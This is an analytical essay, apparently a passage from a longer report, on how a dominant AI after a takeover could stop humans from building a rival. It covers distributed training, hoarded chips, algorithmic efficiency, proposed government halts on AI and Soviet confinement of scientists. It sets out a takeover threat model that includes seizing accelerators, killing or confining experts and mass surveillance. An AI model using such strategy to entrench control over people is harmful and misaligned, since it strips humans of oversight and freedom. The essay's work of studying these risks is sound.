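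In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo that avoids most of this traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps before sharing how its weights have changed. A program combines the changes from all the sites, and each site resumes training from the result. In tests on small models, DiLoCo worked about as well as ordinary training while the sites communicated 500 times less. Later methods reduce the traffic further by sending only the largest changes and rounding them off.

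Developers have since used these ideas for larger models. In November 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect finished training INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, using machines on three continents. In March 2026 a project called Templar published Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights. Contributors had trained it over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which are pieces of text a little shorter than a word on average.

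Training takes roughly six FLOP per weight per token, so Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. That is eight times as much as INTELLECT-1, but about a thousandth as much as Grok 4, a frontier model. So people have shown that they can train a fairly large model on scattered machines, but not one close to frontier scale.

Scattered gaming cards would be harder to use for training than scattered servers. Ordinary training needs around 16 bytes of memory per weight, because the program keeps several numbers for each one. A 72-billion-weight model therefore needs more than a terabyte, which takes 15 H100s or 48 RTX 4090s. With DiLoCo, every site needs that much memory because it holds its own copy of the model. Researchers are working on ways to divide a single copy among distant machines, but those machines have to exchange data much more often.

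A dominant AI would probably also control the internet, or at least watch it. Regular transfers of many gigabytes between the same few hundred places would look suspicious even if the AI couldn't read them. People could carry the data by hand instead, since 144 gigabytes fits on a memory card, but nobody has trained a large model this way. Couriers might take days between exchanges, and copies of a model that train separately for too long diverge and become harder to combine.

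### Models people have already downloaded

Survivors might be able to use existing open-weight models instead of training one from scratch. The best of these are only months behind closed models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 has a trillion weights, but Epoch AI notes that they take up only 500 gigabytes in a compressed format. A cheap portable drive can hold that. The dominant AI could delete copies from computers connected to the internet, but it would have to find a disconnected drive before it could reach the copy on it.

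Scattered hardware is also much better suited to running a downloaded model than to training a new one. One server with eight H100s has enough memory for Kimi K2.6 and doesn't need to exchange data with any other site. Enthusiasts have run an earlier version of Kimi on two high-end desktop Macs, though more slowly. To stop this, the dominant AI would have to look for individual machines.

A few thousand chips could run many copies of an existing model. Epoch AI calculates that the 3.4 million newest Nvidia chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second with Kimi K2.6. The lower figure is for long tasks in which the model has a lot of text in its context. If people kept 0.1% of those chips, about 3,400, they could run between 14,000 and 570,000 copies at once at 35 tokens a second each. That assumes complete racks in good condition, and a collection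 of older servers would run fewer.

Besides helping engineers rebuild fabs, copies of today's open-weight models could attack computers. In a test described by Bogaart and colleagues, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser without human help, for about $1,000 each. It developed the exploits from security fixes that the developers had published but users had not yet received. The same approach failed against Chrome.

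The Firefox result is weak evidence that people could use such a model against a dominant AI. The attack worked because of the delay between publishing a fix and installing it, and an AI that ran its own computers could install fixes immediately. It could also use a much better model than GLM 5.3 to look for flaws. Attacks on poorly maintained equipment, such as old machinery at a power station, seem more likely to work.

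People could also try to improve a downloaded model through more post-training that rewards it for correct answers. Most of the computing goes into producing the answers, which separate machines can do independently, so slow connections matter less than in pre-training. Prime Intellect used this method over the internet in 2025 to turn an existing model with 32 billion weights into INTELLECT-2. The gains were small, but the project showed that scattered groups could continue training where a company had stopped.

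It is unclear whether enough of this work could turn an old open-weight model into a rival AI. The dominant AI would have started with better weights and would have far more chips to improve them. If it was confident of staying ahead, it could leave most of the downloaded copies alone. Otherwise, closing fabs and seizing data centres would not be enough, and it would have to find nearly every machine that could run or improve those models, including some in people's homes.

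## How fast is the computing needed for a dangerous AI falling?

With today's methods, a group that had hidden 1,000 H100s would need about 40 years to match Grok 4's training run. But developers keep finding ways to get the same capability with less computing, so a hoard too small this year might be big enough later. How long a dominant AI could rely on taking people's chips depends on how fast these methods improve, and on whether they would keep improving without the AI companies.

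### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of computing yields. Researchers measure it by comparing the computing used to train models from different years that get the same score on a test. If one year's model took 9 × 10²³ FLOP and the next year's took 3 × 10²³, efficiency has tripled.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gave the best-known early estimate, using more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. It found that the computing needed to reach a given score had halved about every 8 months, a gain of nearly 3-fold a year. The plausible range was 5 to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. Developers also used much more computing power over this period, which improved performance even more than better methods did.

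Later estimates vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks only at models that reached their level of capability with less training computing than any earlier model. It estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level fell about 60-fold a year, halving every two months, though this figure depends on how much weight each level gets.

Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, now estimates that the computing needed for a given level of performance falls about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. He explains in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that the range is so wide because companies often keep their training computing secret and models soon get nearly everything right on most tests. An estimate may therefore depend on a handful of models. For example, GPT-5 came out about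 a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and took around a fifth of the computing. If that rate held for a year, the computing needed would fall 5¹²-fold, or about 244 million-fold.

### Where the gains come from

A 10-fold gain every year for six years would compound to a million-fold gain. Ho doubts that network designs and training procedures have changed enough since 2019 to explain a gain that large, and two other explanations have become more prominent.

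Some inventions help large projects much more than small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small networks with and without a series of well-known improvements. Together, these gave less than a 10-fold gain. Adding other people's estimates for improvements the team couldn't test brought the total to less than 100-fold, whereas the 2024 study implied 22,000-fold.

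They then compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older network design that reads text one piece at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If the gap keeps widening at this rate, the switch to transformers cut the computing needed for a large model in 2023 by a factor of several hundred.

This makes the yearly figures misleading. Suppose an invention cuts the computing needed by 10-fold for a small project and 100-fold for a large one. Developers who adopt it and then build ever larger models will seem to become more efficient every year, even if nobody invents anything else. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that 88% of the gains they could account for, on a logarithmic scale, came from two changes of this kind. One was the transformer, and the other was a correction to how developers divided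 their computing between bigger networks and more data. For a tiny project of 10¹⁶ FLOP, they think the total gain from 2012 to 2023 could be only 20-fold, or about 1.3-fold a year.

But they trained their LSTMs with less than 10¹⁷ FLOP and extrapolated the trend to models trained with more than 100,000 times as much, so the exact multiples could be far off.

Better training data is the other explanation. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that few recent changes to the algorithms have had a massive effect and that better data matters far more. Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) tested this by separating improvements in models since 2019 from improvements in public data sets. GPT-2, a 2019 model, learned mostly from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. Newer data sets draw on far more of the web, and their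 makers use software to pick out the pages that improve a model most. Patel and Han found that most of the gain came from the data, though they call it "naive" to conclude that the work on models mattered much less.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, tries to separate these effects in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer itself, have given less than a 10-fold gain, or about 30% a year. He checks this against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 but costs $73 to train instead of about $43,000. He divides this 600-fold saving into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 8-fold from better data, 5-fold from better learning algorithms and 2.5-fold from fitting the program to the hardware. The division is a guess, and Byrnes says he has never trained a large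 language model, but his 30% a year agrees well with the small-scale result from Gundlach and colleagues.

### When could a hidden group catch up?

Suppose a dangerous AI now takes C FLOP to train, survivors can muster R FLOP, and efficiency grows by a factor of g each year. After T years the requirement has fallen to C/gᵀ. Survivors have enough when this equals R, which gives:

T = ln(C/R) / ln(g)

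Here ln is the natural logarithm. If survivors have a thousandth of the computing they need, C/R is 1,000 and ln(C/R) is about 6.9. The gap then closes in about 6 years if g is 3 (6.9 ÷ 1.1) and about 26 years if g is 1.3 (6.9 ÷ 0.26).

The table applies the formula to hoards of different sizes. It assumes that training a rival AI would take 10²⁸ FLOP, twenty times as much as Grok 4, and that survivors are willing to spend a year on it.

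| Hidden H100-equivalents | Gap (C/R) | Wait at g = 10 | Wait at g = 3 | Wait at g = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 50,000 | 5 years | 10 years | 41 years |
| 1,000 | 800 | 3 years | 6 years | 25 years |
| 15,000 | 53 | 2 years | 4 years | 15 years |
| 400,000 | 2 | 4 months | 8 months | 3 years |

The value of C, 10²⁸, is only an assumption, and it would rise if the dominant AI kept improving and a rival had to be better to threaten it. But an error in C matters less than an error in g. If a rival needed ten times as much computing, survivors would have to wait 2 more years at g = 3 and 9 more at g = 1.3.

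The formula also treats R as fixed, although chips wear out. If survivors lost 9% of their chips a year, the 26-year wait at g = 1.3 would become 41 years. If they lost 20% a year, it would become about 175 years, because the losses would cancel nearly all the progress. At g = 3, losing 20% a year would add less than two years.

Survivors could make up for some of this by training for longer. If they keep the same chips and methods throughout, the run length that gets them a finished model soonest is 1/ln(g) years. That is 11 months at g = 3 and almost four years at g = 1.3. Anyone planning a longer run would finish sooner by waiting for improved methods before starting.

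### Would progress continue after the AI companies were gone?

Today's rate of progress comes from thousands of researchers running experiments on huge clusters. Targeted suppression would remove most of those researchers and nearly all the clusters, so g would almost certainly fall.

Some of the gains would stop immediately for a hidden group with a fixed number of chips. It could still use the transformer, but it would no longer get the extra benefit of building larger models every year. The gains from fitting programs to hardware are also limited, since nobody can use more than 100% of a chip.

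Data would also improve more slowly. AI companies spend billions of dollars on it, including payments to human experts. Survivors could distil a downloaded model, training new ones on its answers. In one early example, a smaller model called DistilBERT kept 97% of the original's capabilities with 3% of the training computing. But distillation is mainly a way to approach the level of an existing model with less computing, and survivors would need a model better than the existing one to threaten the dominant AI.

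The computing needed to run a model is also falling. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms cut it by a factor of about three each year. Byrnes attributes most of this to companies training small models on the output of ever better large ones. Those gains would also stop if nobody were building better large models.

New ideas would be harder to find without large experiments. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Conversely, correcting how developers split their computing between data and network size made little difference until models became very large, and researchers had to run many big training runs to discover the correction. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing could slow the discovery of better algorithms as well as their use.

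Economists who study AI research often assume that efficiency depends on the total research effort to date. Ho reports estimates scattered around the point where doubling this total doubles efficiency. Suppose the total equals three years of work at today's pace, and survivors can manage 1% of that pace. They would need 300 years to double the total, and efficiency would improve by only about 0.3% in the first year. Even at 30% of today's pace, the first-year improvement would be about 10%. The three years and the survivors' pace are both guesses, but on this rough calculation, g = 1.3 seems to overstate how fast the survivors would progress.

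Downloaded AI models could change this by doing the work of the missing researchers. A few thousand hidden chips could run tens of thousands of copies, and AI already speeds up programming at the leading companies. At OpenAI, contributors to its Codex programming tool completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 2% a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. However, the copies would use the same chips the survivors needed for experiments, so they would be most useful for improving data, devising tests and working out ideas on paper.

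Ho notes that models improved a lot in the past year without much growth in training computing, which also gives survivors some hope. For a year or two, survivors could use published ideas that nobody had fully exploited. After that, g would probably be between 1 and 1.3 for a small group with few chips. A large group with thousands of chips and good AI models might do better, perhaps reaching 2, though it would be easier to find.

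### Could one chip be enough?

All of this assumes that the requirement falls gradually, but Byrnes thinks it could collapse. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that large language models are the wrong kind of algorithm for superintelligence, and that someone will eventually find one that works more like the human brain. He guesses that about one gaming graphics card could be enough to run such an AI at a human level, and even to train it from scratch. By his estimate, training would take a thousandth of the computing used to train the language models of 2022.

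Byrnes also thinks that once the new method did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence might take 30 person-years of research or less. By his estimate, tens of thousands of groups around the world would have enough hardware to do the training. He expects the method to arrive in 5 to 25 years, but has little confidence in either number.

His main evidence is the human brain. The instructions for building one fit in the genome, which is quite small, and brains with the same basic design have learned farming, physics and computer programming. So a fairly simple learning method must exist, though nobody has worked out what it is.

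*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) is where Byrnes estimates how much computing this method would need:

1. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between its cells, and each passes on a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second. That is 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals a second.
2. Each signal does roughly the work of one arithmetic operation, or less.
3. A computer would not have to imitate the cells. Multiplying two numbers on a laptop is far quicker than simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator that is multiplying them.
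4. So 10¹⁴ operations a second should be more than enough to match a person. An RTX 4090 gaming card can do about 8 × 10¹³.
5. Raising a child for 20 years takes only 20 times as much brain activity as one year of adult work, so training should be affordable too.

Byrnes gave a 75% chance that a gaming computer with this card could run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, after researchers had spent a few years making the method efficient. Yudkowsky wouldn't be surprised if people could eventually run human-level AI on a home computer from 1995, though he thinks this might take a hundred or a thousand years.

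A thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-4 is 2 × 10²² FLOP. Ten H100s could do that in about eight weeks, but a single RTX 4090 would need roughly ten years. Byrnes expects researchers would in practice use about ten H100s, which the dominant AI would also find very hard to track.

### The case against a low floor

Critics doubt that a graphics card can do the brain's work so efficiently. A commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out that these cards reach their top speed only on dense arithmetic, in which every number is used. Most of the brain's connections are inactive at any moment, and graphics cards handle such sparse activity much less efficiently.

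Memory is another constraint. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of information, which would fit easily on an RTX 4090 graphics card. He later raised the limit to about 100 gigabytes, roughly four times what the card can hold, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. Byrnes kept his overall conclusion. Another AI researcher, Jacob Cannell, argued that memory needs would raise the number of graphics cards required for training to about 1,000.

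*Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* estimates that a person's brain performs between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations in its first 30 years, and predicts that human-level AI will need about as much training computing as GPT-4. This is an argument against Byrnes, but it would not reassure a dominant AI much, because a group with 1,000 H100s could match GPT-4's training run in 19 months.

It is harder to say whether anyone could find the method. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of how the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) learns, and none has led to a program that can do what the cortex does. Byrnes replies that a simple idea can go undiscovered for a long time. He compares it to the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that was still unsolved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize.

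In his reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, Greenblatt expects an inefficient version of any new method to come first, on a very large cluster. More than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, he thinks, someone would have used a much bigger computer to train an AI that could do large parts of AI research. He also points out that the basic recipe for today's language models would fit in a 30-page guide, yet people took many years to work it out.

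Greenblatt was arguing about a world with no takeover. If he is right, a dominant AI that removed all the large clusters would also remove the usual way of developing small, efficient models. Survivors would have to develop efficient models without first building inefficient ones. The brain shows that an efficient method exists, but evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce it.

### How long would targeted suppression hold?

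If the computing requirement falls gradually, and g drops to 1.3 or less once the AI companies are gone, targeted suppression could contain a group with about 1,000 chips for decades. New fabs would then be a greater danger to the dominant AI than better algorithms. A fab that gave survivors 100 times as many chips would help them as much as almost 18 years of algorithmic progress at g = 1.3, and people might rebuild such a fab in three to ten years using old DUV machines.

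If g somehow stayed at 3, the same group would catch up in about six years. The dominant AI could gain time by finding more of the hidden chips, but only about two years for each tenfold cut in what people had left. It would have to keep finding smaller hoards, and within about a decade 16 H100s might be enough for a dangerous AI. A government that wanted to stop AI development would face the same problem, so *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes restricting research on algorithms as well as large training runs.

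On Byrnes's view, seizing accelerators would give the dominant AI little lasting protection, because someone with the right idea could build a rival on a few old servers or gaming cards. The dominant AI would have to stop people from finding or sharing that idea, which would mean watching anyone with a computer and some knowledge of mathematics or neuroscience.

Killing or confining the experts would still delay the discovery. Suppose that at today's level of effort, the chance that someone finds the method is 5% a year, which roughly fits Byrnes's range. If suppression cut the effort to a tenth, and the yearly chance fell in proportion, the chance of discovery over 26 years would be about 12%. A dominant AI with a small lead might consider that too risky and extend its control to the whole population.

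A dominant AI with a large lead might not care about small rival projects. Byrnes worries about such projects partly because even one AI as clever as von Neumann could design a pandemic, but a pandemic would not harm an AI that no longer needed human workers. The dominant AI would also probably find the brain-like method first, and could run it on far more hardware. If it had taken most of the world's 40 million H100-equivalents, it would have millions of times as much computing power as a rival with ten H100s.

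## What would governments have to police to halt frontier AI?

To halt AI development, governments would have to control the same chips, software and experts as a dominant AI trying to prevent a rival. Plans for such a halt are useful evidence of how much control that takes, because the people who wrote them had to think about how others would cheat.

The most detailed plan for a halt is an international agreement that Scher and colleagues at MIRI's Technical Governance Team drafted in November 2025. The United States and China would run it together until developers could build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. The drafters argue that it has to cover the whole world. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years if only those two countries stopped.

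### Limits on training

The agreement would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a 500th of the computing used to train Grok 4. Scher and colleagues would prefer to restrict models by what they can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit computing instead. They set the limit below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that DeepSeek used to train V3, which leaves some room for methods to improve before permitted models become dangerous.

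Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval. The developer would have to submit its code and let officials examine its data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing, and the code could use only methods on an approved list. Without oversight of these runs, the authorities could not tell how capable the permitted models were becoming, or notice that a developer had found a better method. Anyone could freely train a model with less than 10²² FLOP.

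Older models need a separate rule. By mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many were free to download. Nobody could recall the downloaded copies, and people might keep improving them, so the agreement caps further training of existing models at 10²³ FLOP.

### Finding and watching the chips

These limits would be useless if people could train models in secret. Owners would have 120 days to put every group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared site. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running 8-bit arithmetic efficiently, would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The earlier estimate of five years was based on slower 16-bit arithmetic and chips sitting idle more of the time.

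The limit of 16 is a compromise, because a higher one would let people train bigger models in secret and a lower one would affect more ordinary owners. The drafters think 100,000 chips are easy to find and 10,000 probably are too, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect groups of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult. They admit that even 16 would be hard to enforce and that governments might have to lower the limit to eight. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals have that many. But the rule also covers hardware designed for other purposes, so a gaming café with 100 RTX 4090 cards would be just over the limit.

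To find the existing chips, governments would combine sales records, electricity use, satellite images, interviews with data centre technicians and ordinary police work. Tracking only new chips would be much easier, and new chips would soon outnumber the old ones. The drafters reject tracking only new chips because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total.

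Inspectors would follow new chips from the fab to a declared data centre. Any fab they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and the two leading countries could limit yearly production. Otherwise, a country could join the agreement, stockpile chips or build many fabs, and then leave.

Inspectors would also need to know what the declared chips were doing, because the agreement lets people keep using existing AI models. They could install cameras, measure power use and rerun a sample of the work a data centre had declared. They could also require cables between the chips that are fast enough for running a model but too slow for training one. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

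Governments would not need a large number of inspectors to monitor data centres, though finding undeclared chips would take many more. The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, while Epoch AI has identified 99 large AI data centres. American regulators keep two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. At that rate, the 1,360 data centres in the high count given earlier would need about 2,700 inspectors, or perhaps 10,000 if they worked in shifts.

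### What would it take to enforce a research ban?

The agreement would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. The ban would cover research on better chips, better ways of making them, and methods for training one model across scattered sites. Nobody could fund, publish or teach the banned research. Work on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, could continue.

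Restricting research is the most intrusive part of the plan, but the chip limits depend on it. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a safe limit of 16 H100s would fall to five after one year and fewer than two after two, and governments would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor billions of people and think it would be wrong even if they could, so their plan restricts thousands of researchers instead.

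The ban on scattered training may already be too late. Covenant-72B, trained by volunteers over the internet in March 2026, used about half the compute allowed by the 10²⁴ FLOP limit. 63 sites with 16 H100s each could reach the limit in about four weeks if the methods for combining them worked well enough. Linking the sites this way would be illegal, but inspectors would have to notice the internet traffic or get a tip-off to find out.

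To enforce the research ban, American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on the banned topics or were working on related ones. They would also track where those people worked and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. The table combines the drafters' estimates of how many people might be relevant with a guess that one interviewer would see four people a day for 220 days a year.

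| Group | People | Interviewers needed to see everyone once a year |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff at top AI companies | About 5,000 | 6 |
| People attending top AI conferences | About 70,000 | 80 |
| Employees of major AI hardware companies | About 1 million | 1,100 |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | 10 million or so | 11,000 |

A large government could manage even the last figure. The drafters think the group that matters most is far smaller, probably in the hundreds. They cite David Luan, who led an AI lab at Amazon and said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget.

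But interviewing people is much easier than finding out whether they are lying. Someone can have an idea at home and test it on one gaming graphics card. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice big secret projects, but concede that a new kind of AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. They would start by restricting funding and publication, since most researchers want to obey the law and get paid. This would slow the field a lot, but it would not reliably stop someone from discovering the brain-like method that Byrnes expects.

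Existing AI models are a further problem, which has grown since August 2025. The drafters thought then that models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much, so inspectors could mostly ignore how people used them. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the acceleration came from using AI in the research.

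A halt that began now would therefore have to stop people from using existing models for banned research. Inspectors could check requests at the declared data centres, though this would reduce users' privacy. But Kimi K2.6 can run on an eight-chip server, which is below the 16-chip limit. To prevent banned research on such servers, governments would have to lower the limit, confiscate copies of the models or inspect people's computers.

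A ban on publishing and teaching would also face legal challenges in the United States. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even someone who has never worked for the government. The courts have never settled whether this violates the First Amendment. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A ban on machine learning research would be harder to defend, because the same mathematics has many harmless uses.

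Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian government could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They reply that the present course is worse, since it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. That is a strong answer for readers who expect superintelligence soon, but those who don't would be giving up some of their freedom for very little benefit.

### Catching and stopping violators

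Satellites and electricity records can't show what is happening inside a military base, so the agreement would rely heavily on informers. It would protect them from retaliation, void any contract that required their silence, and offer them and their families asylum.

Inspectors could also demand to see a suspicious site. The country would have to let them in within 24 hours, and would face at most 20 such inspections a year. But the United States and China would both have to approve each one, so either could block an inspection of its own territory, and the other would have to rely on its own spies.

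Detection alone would not stop a government that broke the rules openly. The agreement therefore allows members to respond with sanctions, then with cyberattacks, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. Members could also take these steps against countries that had never joined. They would promise not to retaliate against an attack that followed the rules, though it is hard to believe a nuclear power would keep that promise after a strike on its territory.

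The threat has to be credible partly because the chips would still exist, so a country that left the agreement could start a banned training run almost immediately in its own declared data centres. The drafters estimate that if governments had removed the chips and the supply chain instead, rebuilding might take that country a decade or more.

### Dismantling the supply chain

David Krueger proposed that in April 2026. Governments would close the leading-edge fabs and the companies that supply them, and get rid of the advanced chips already in data centres. They would compensate the companies and buy back any remaining chips, perhaps well above the market price. Krueger thinks consumers would lose little except AI, since phones and laptops have not improved much in recent years.

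His plan goes far beyond the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Bernie Sanders introduced in March. That bill would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed AI safety legislation. It would slow the growth of computing power in the United States but leave all existing chips running.

Krueger wants an international agreement that lets countries check on each other. He accepts that governments might have to watch former industry workers in case they set up again in secret, but he says the plan would need nothing close to mass surveillance. If nobody watched them, surviving engineers could make useful chips on old DUV machines in perhaps three to five years.

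For the first few years, governments could probably halt frontier AI by policing only a small share of the population. Scher and colleagues count almost 900,000 employees at ten major hardware companies, many of whom have nothing to do with AI chips, and think only a few thousand may be crucial. Even a million people would be only about one in 8,000 worldwide.

However, Krueger does not propose banning research into algorithms. If algorithms kept improving, the chips governments had missed and the gaming cards people had kept could become dangerous.

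Krueger says the plan will work less well the longer governments wait, because more companies will learn to make advanced chips, more chips will be in circulation, and the models people can download will be better. He fears that governments that delay might drift into mass surveillance as dangerous AI gets cheaper, or panic after a disaster and start bombing data centres. He argues for acting early because it would need less surveillance than acting late.

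### A ban on dangerous abilities

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would restrict what models can do instead of how much computing they use. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and it has not become law. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill would permanently ban any AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules.

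After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Sanders and Casar explain in a one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, that the department would monitor the most advanced models at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities. Violators could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means a court dissolves them.

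The hardest part of the bill to enforce is its ban on developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". The bill defines these as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the ability to automate AI research or greatly speed it up. Others include a system's ability to help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, hack into computers and modify its own functions.

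Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill would outlaw AI that companies already use. The sponsors claimed in their press release that today's models can hack into computers and automate research. The magazine also complains that people could go to prison for reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. This matters because developers often can't know what a model will be able to do until they train it. That problem led MIRI's drafters to limit computing instead.

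The word "possess" could make the bill reach much further than its sponsors seem to intend. If the open-weight model GLM 5.3's ability to break into Firefox counts as a banned trait, everyone with a copy on a hard drive would possess an illegal system. Prosecutors would probably concentrate on companies, as they do with many broad laws. But to remove every copy, the government would have to search private computers.

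Other critics are closer to the sponsors' position. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports a new AI agency and can imagine a temporary pause lasting several years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country. Roll Call reports that the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach". Some people in the industry oppose any compulsory pause without an international agreement.

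The bill would direct the government to seek such an agreement and to use export controls in the meantime. But it could not stop anyone abroad until other countries joined, and the best Chinese models are probably less than a year behind. Some employees of leading AI companies support it anyway. In November 2026 Casar suggested starting with a "skinny bill" against self-improving AI, which might win some Republican votes.

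### How broad are these plans?

The table places each proposal on the five steps from narrow to broad control. At the second step, every proposal would have governments watch or restrict experts, whereas a dominant AI might confine or kill them.

| Proposal | Steps covered | Whom the authorities would watch | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre moratorium | Part of step 1, in one country | Builders of new data centres | Every existing chip |
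| Krueger's plan | Step 1, part of step 2 and much of step 3 | Former chip industry staff | Hidden chips, gaming cards and better algorithms |
| MIRI agreement | Steps 1 and 2 and most of step 3 | AI and chip companies, AI researchers and owners of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Small groups of chips and research done in private |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Parts of steps 1 and 2, in one country | AI developers, and possibly anyone with a downloaded model | Projects in other countries |

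None of these plans deliberately goes as far as the fourth step, surveillance of everyone. The MIRI agreement comes closest to what a dominant AI would need, and its drafters believed it would have been enough if governments had adopted it in late 2025. They also warned that AI progress could make it inadequate. Since then, the models people can download have improved greatly, AI has begun to speed up AI research, and volunteers have trained a much larger model over the internet. Governments starting today would probably need a lower limit on chips and some control over how people use existing models.

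### Consent and the cost of watching

Many of the weak points in the MIRI agreement exist because governments need people and other countries to accept their rules. Owners keep their chips, hobbyists can have up to 16 H100s, military data centres get gentler inspections, and no country has to admit inspectors more than 20 times a year. Krueger would pay people for the chips they give up. A dominant AI could take every accelerator it found without compensation, and no court or parliament could stop it.

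But public consent makes a ban easier for a government to enforce. If people believe that the ban protects them, engineers will report secret projects and most researchers will move to other work. After a hostile takeover, people would have good reason to hide chips and protect anyone building a rival AI. The dominant AI could offer rewards and threaten punishments, but it would probably have to watch each suspect more closely than a government with public support would.

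A dominant AI could also watch people far more easily than a government could. A government needs a trained person for every interview and inspection, so it has to choose whom to question. The AI could run as many copies of itself as its chips allowed, and use them to question a million engineers in a week, compare all their answers and read every message they sent.

Moving from the third step to the fourth would be enormously expensive for a government and, in a democracy, probably impossible to get past voters. A dominant AI with plenty of chips, sensors and robots might need few additional resources to do it. Human planners stop short of watching everyone partly because they think it would be wrong, and a dominant AI might not share that objection.

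## How did the Soviet Union control its weapons scientists?

The Soviet government confined its weapons scientists, first in prison laboratories and later in closed towns. A dominant AI could use similar methods to control experts without killing them. The Soviet government wanted its scientists to build weapons, whereas a dominant AI would want most experts to stop work. But the Soviet government also had to isolate thousands of skilled people and keep what they knew from reaching its enemies, as the AI would.

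### Designing aircraft in prison

In May 1930 Soviet officials secretly ordered engineers convicted of "wrecking", or sabotage, to work on secret police premises. Many of the charges were false. People called these prison laboratories *sharashki*, from slang for a shady outfit. In one of the earliest, a seized convent in Suzdal, about 19 specialists in plague and related diseases had to develop biological weapons. In 1938 Lavrenty Beria, a senior official in the secret police (then called the NKVD), put the *sharashki* under a single department.

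The best-known prisoner was Andrei Tupolev, the country's leading aircraft designer. The police arrested him and many of his colleagues in 1937, kept him in a Moscow prison for about a year, and then moved him to a bureau called TsKB-29. VVS Air War's *Aviation design in the Gulag and the development of the Tu-2* (2016) describes the bureau's first site, near Moscow, as having three buildings: a barracks, a kitchen and a workplace with desks. Tupolev's team later designed the Tu-2, a bomber that the Soviet air force used in the Second World War.

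Other prisoners designed rocket engines, boilers and guns. Léon Theremin, who had invented an electronic musical instrument, built a listening device that needed no battery. Sergei Korolev, who later ran the Soviet space programme, also worked in a *sharashka*.

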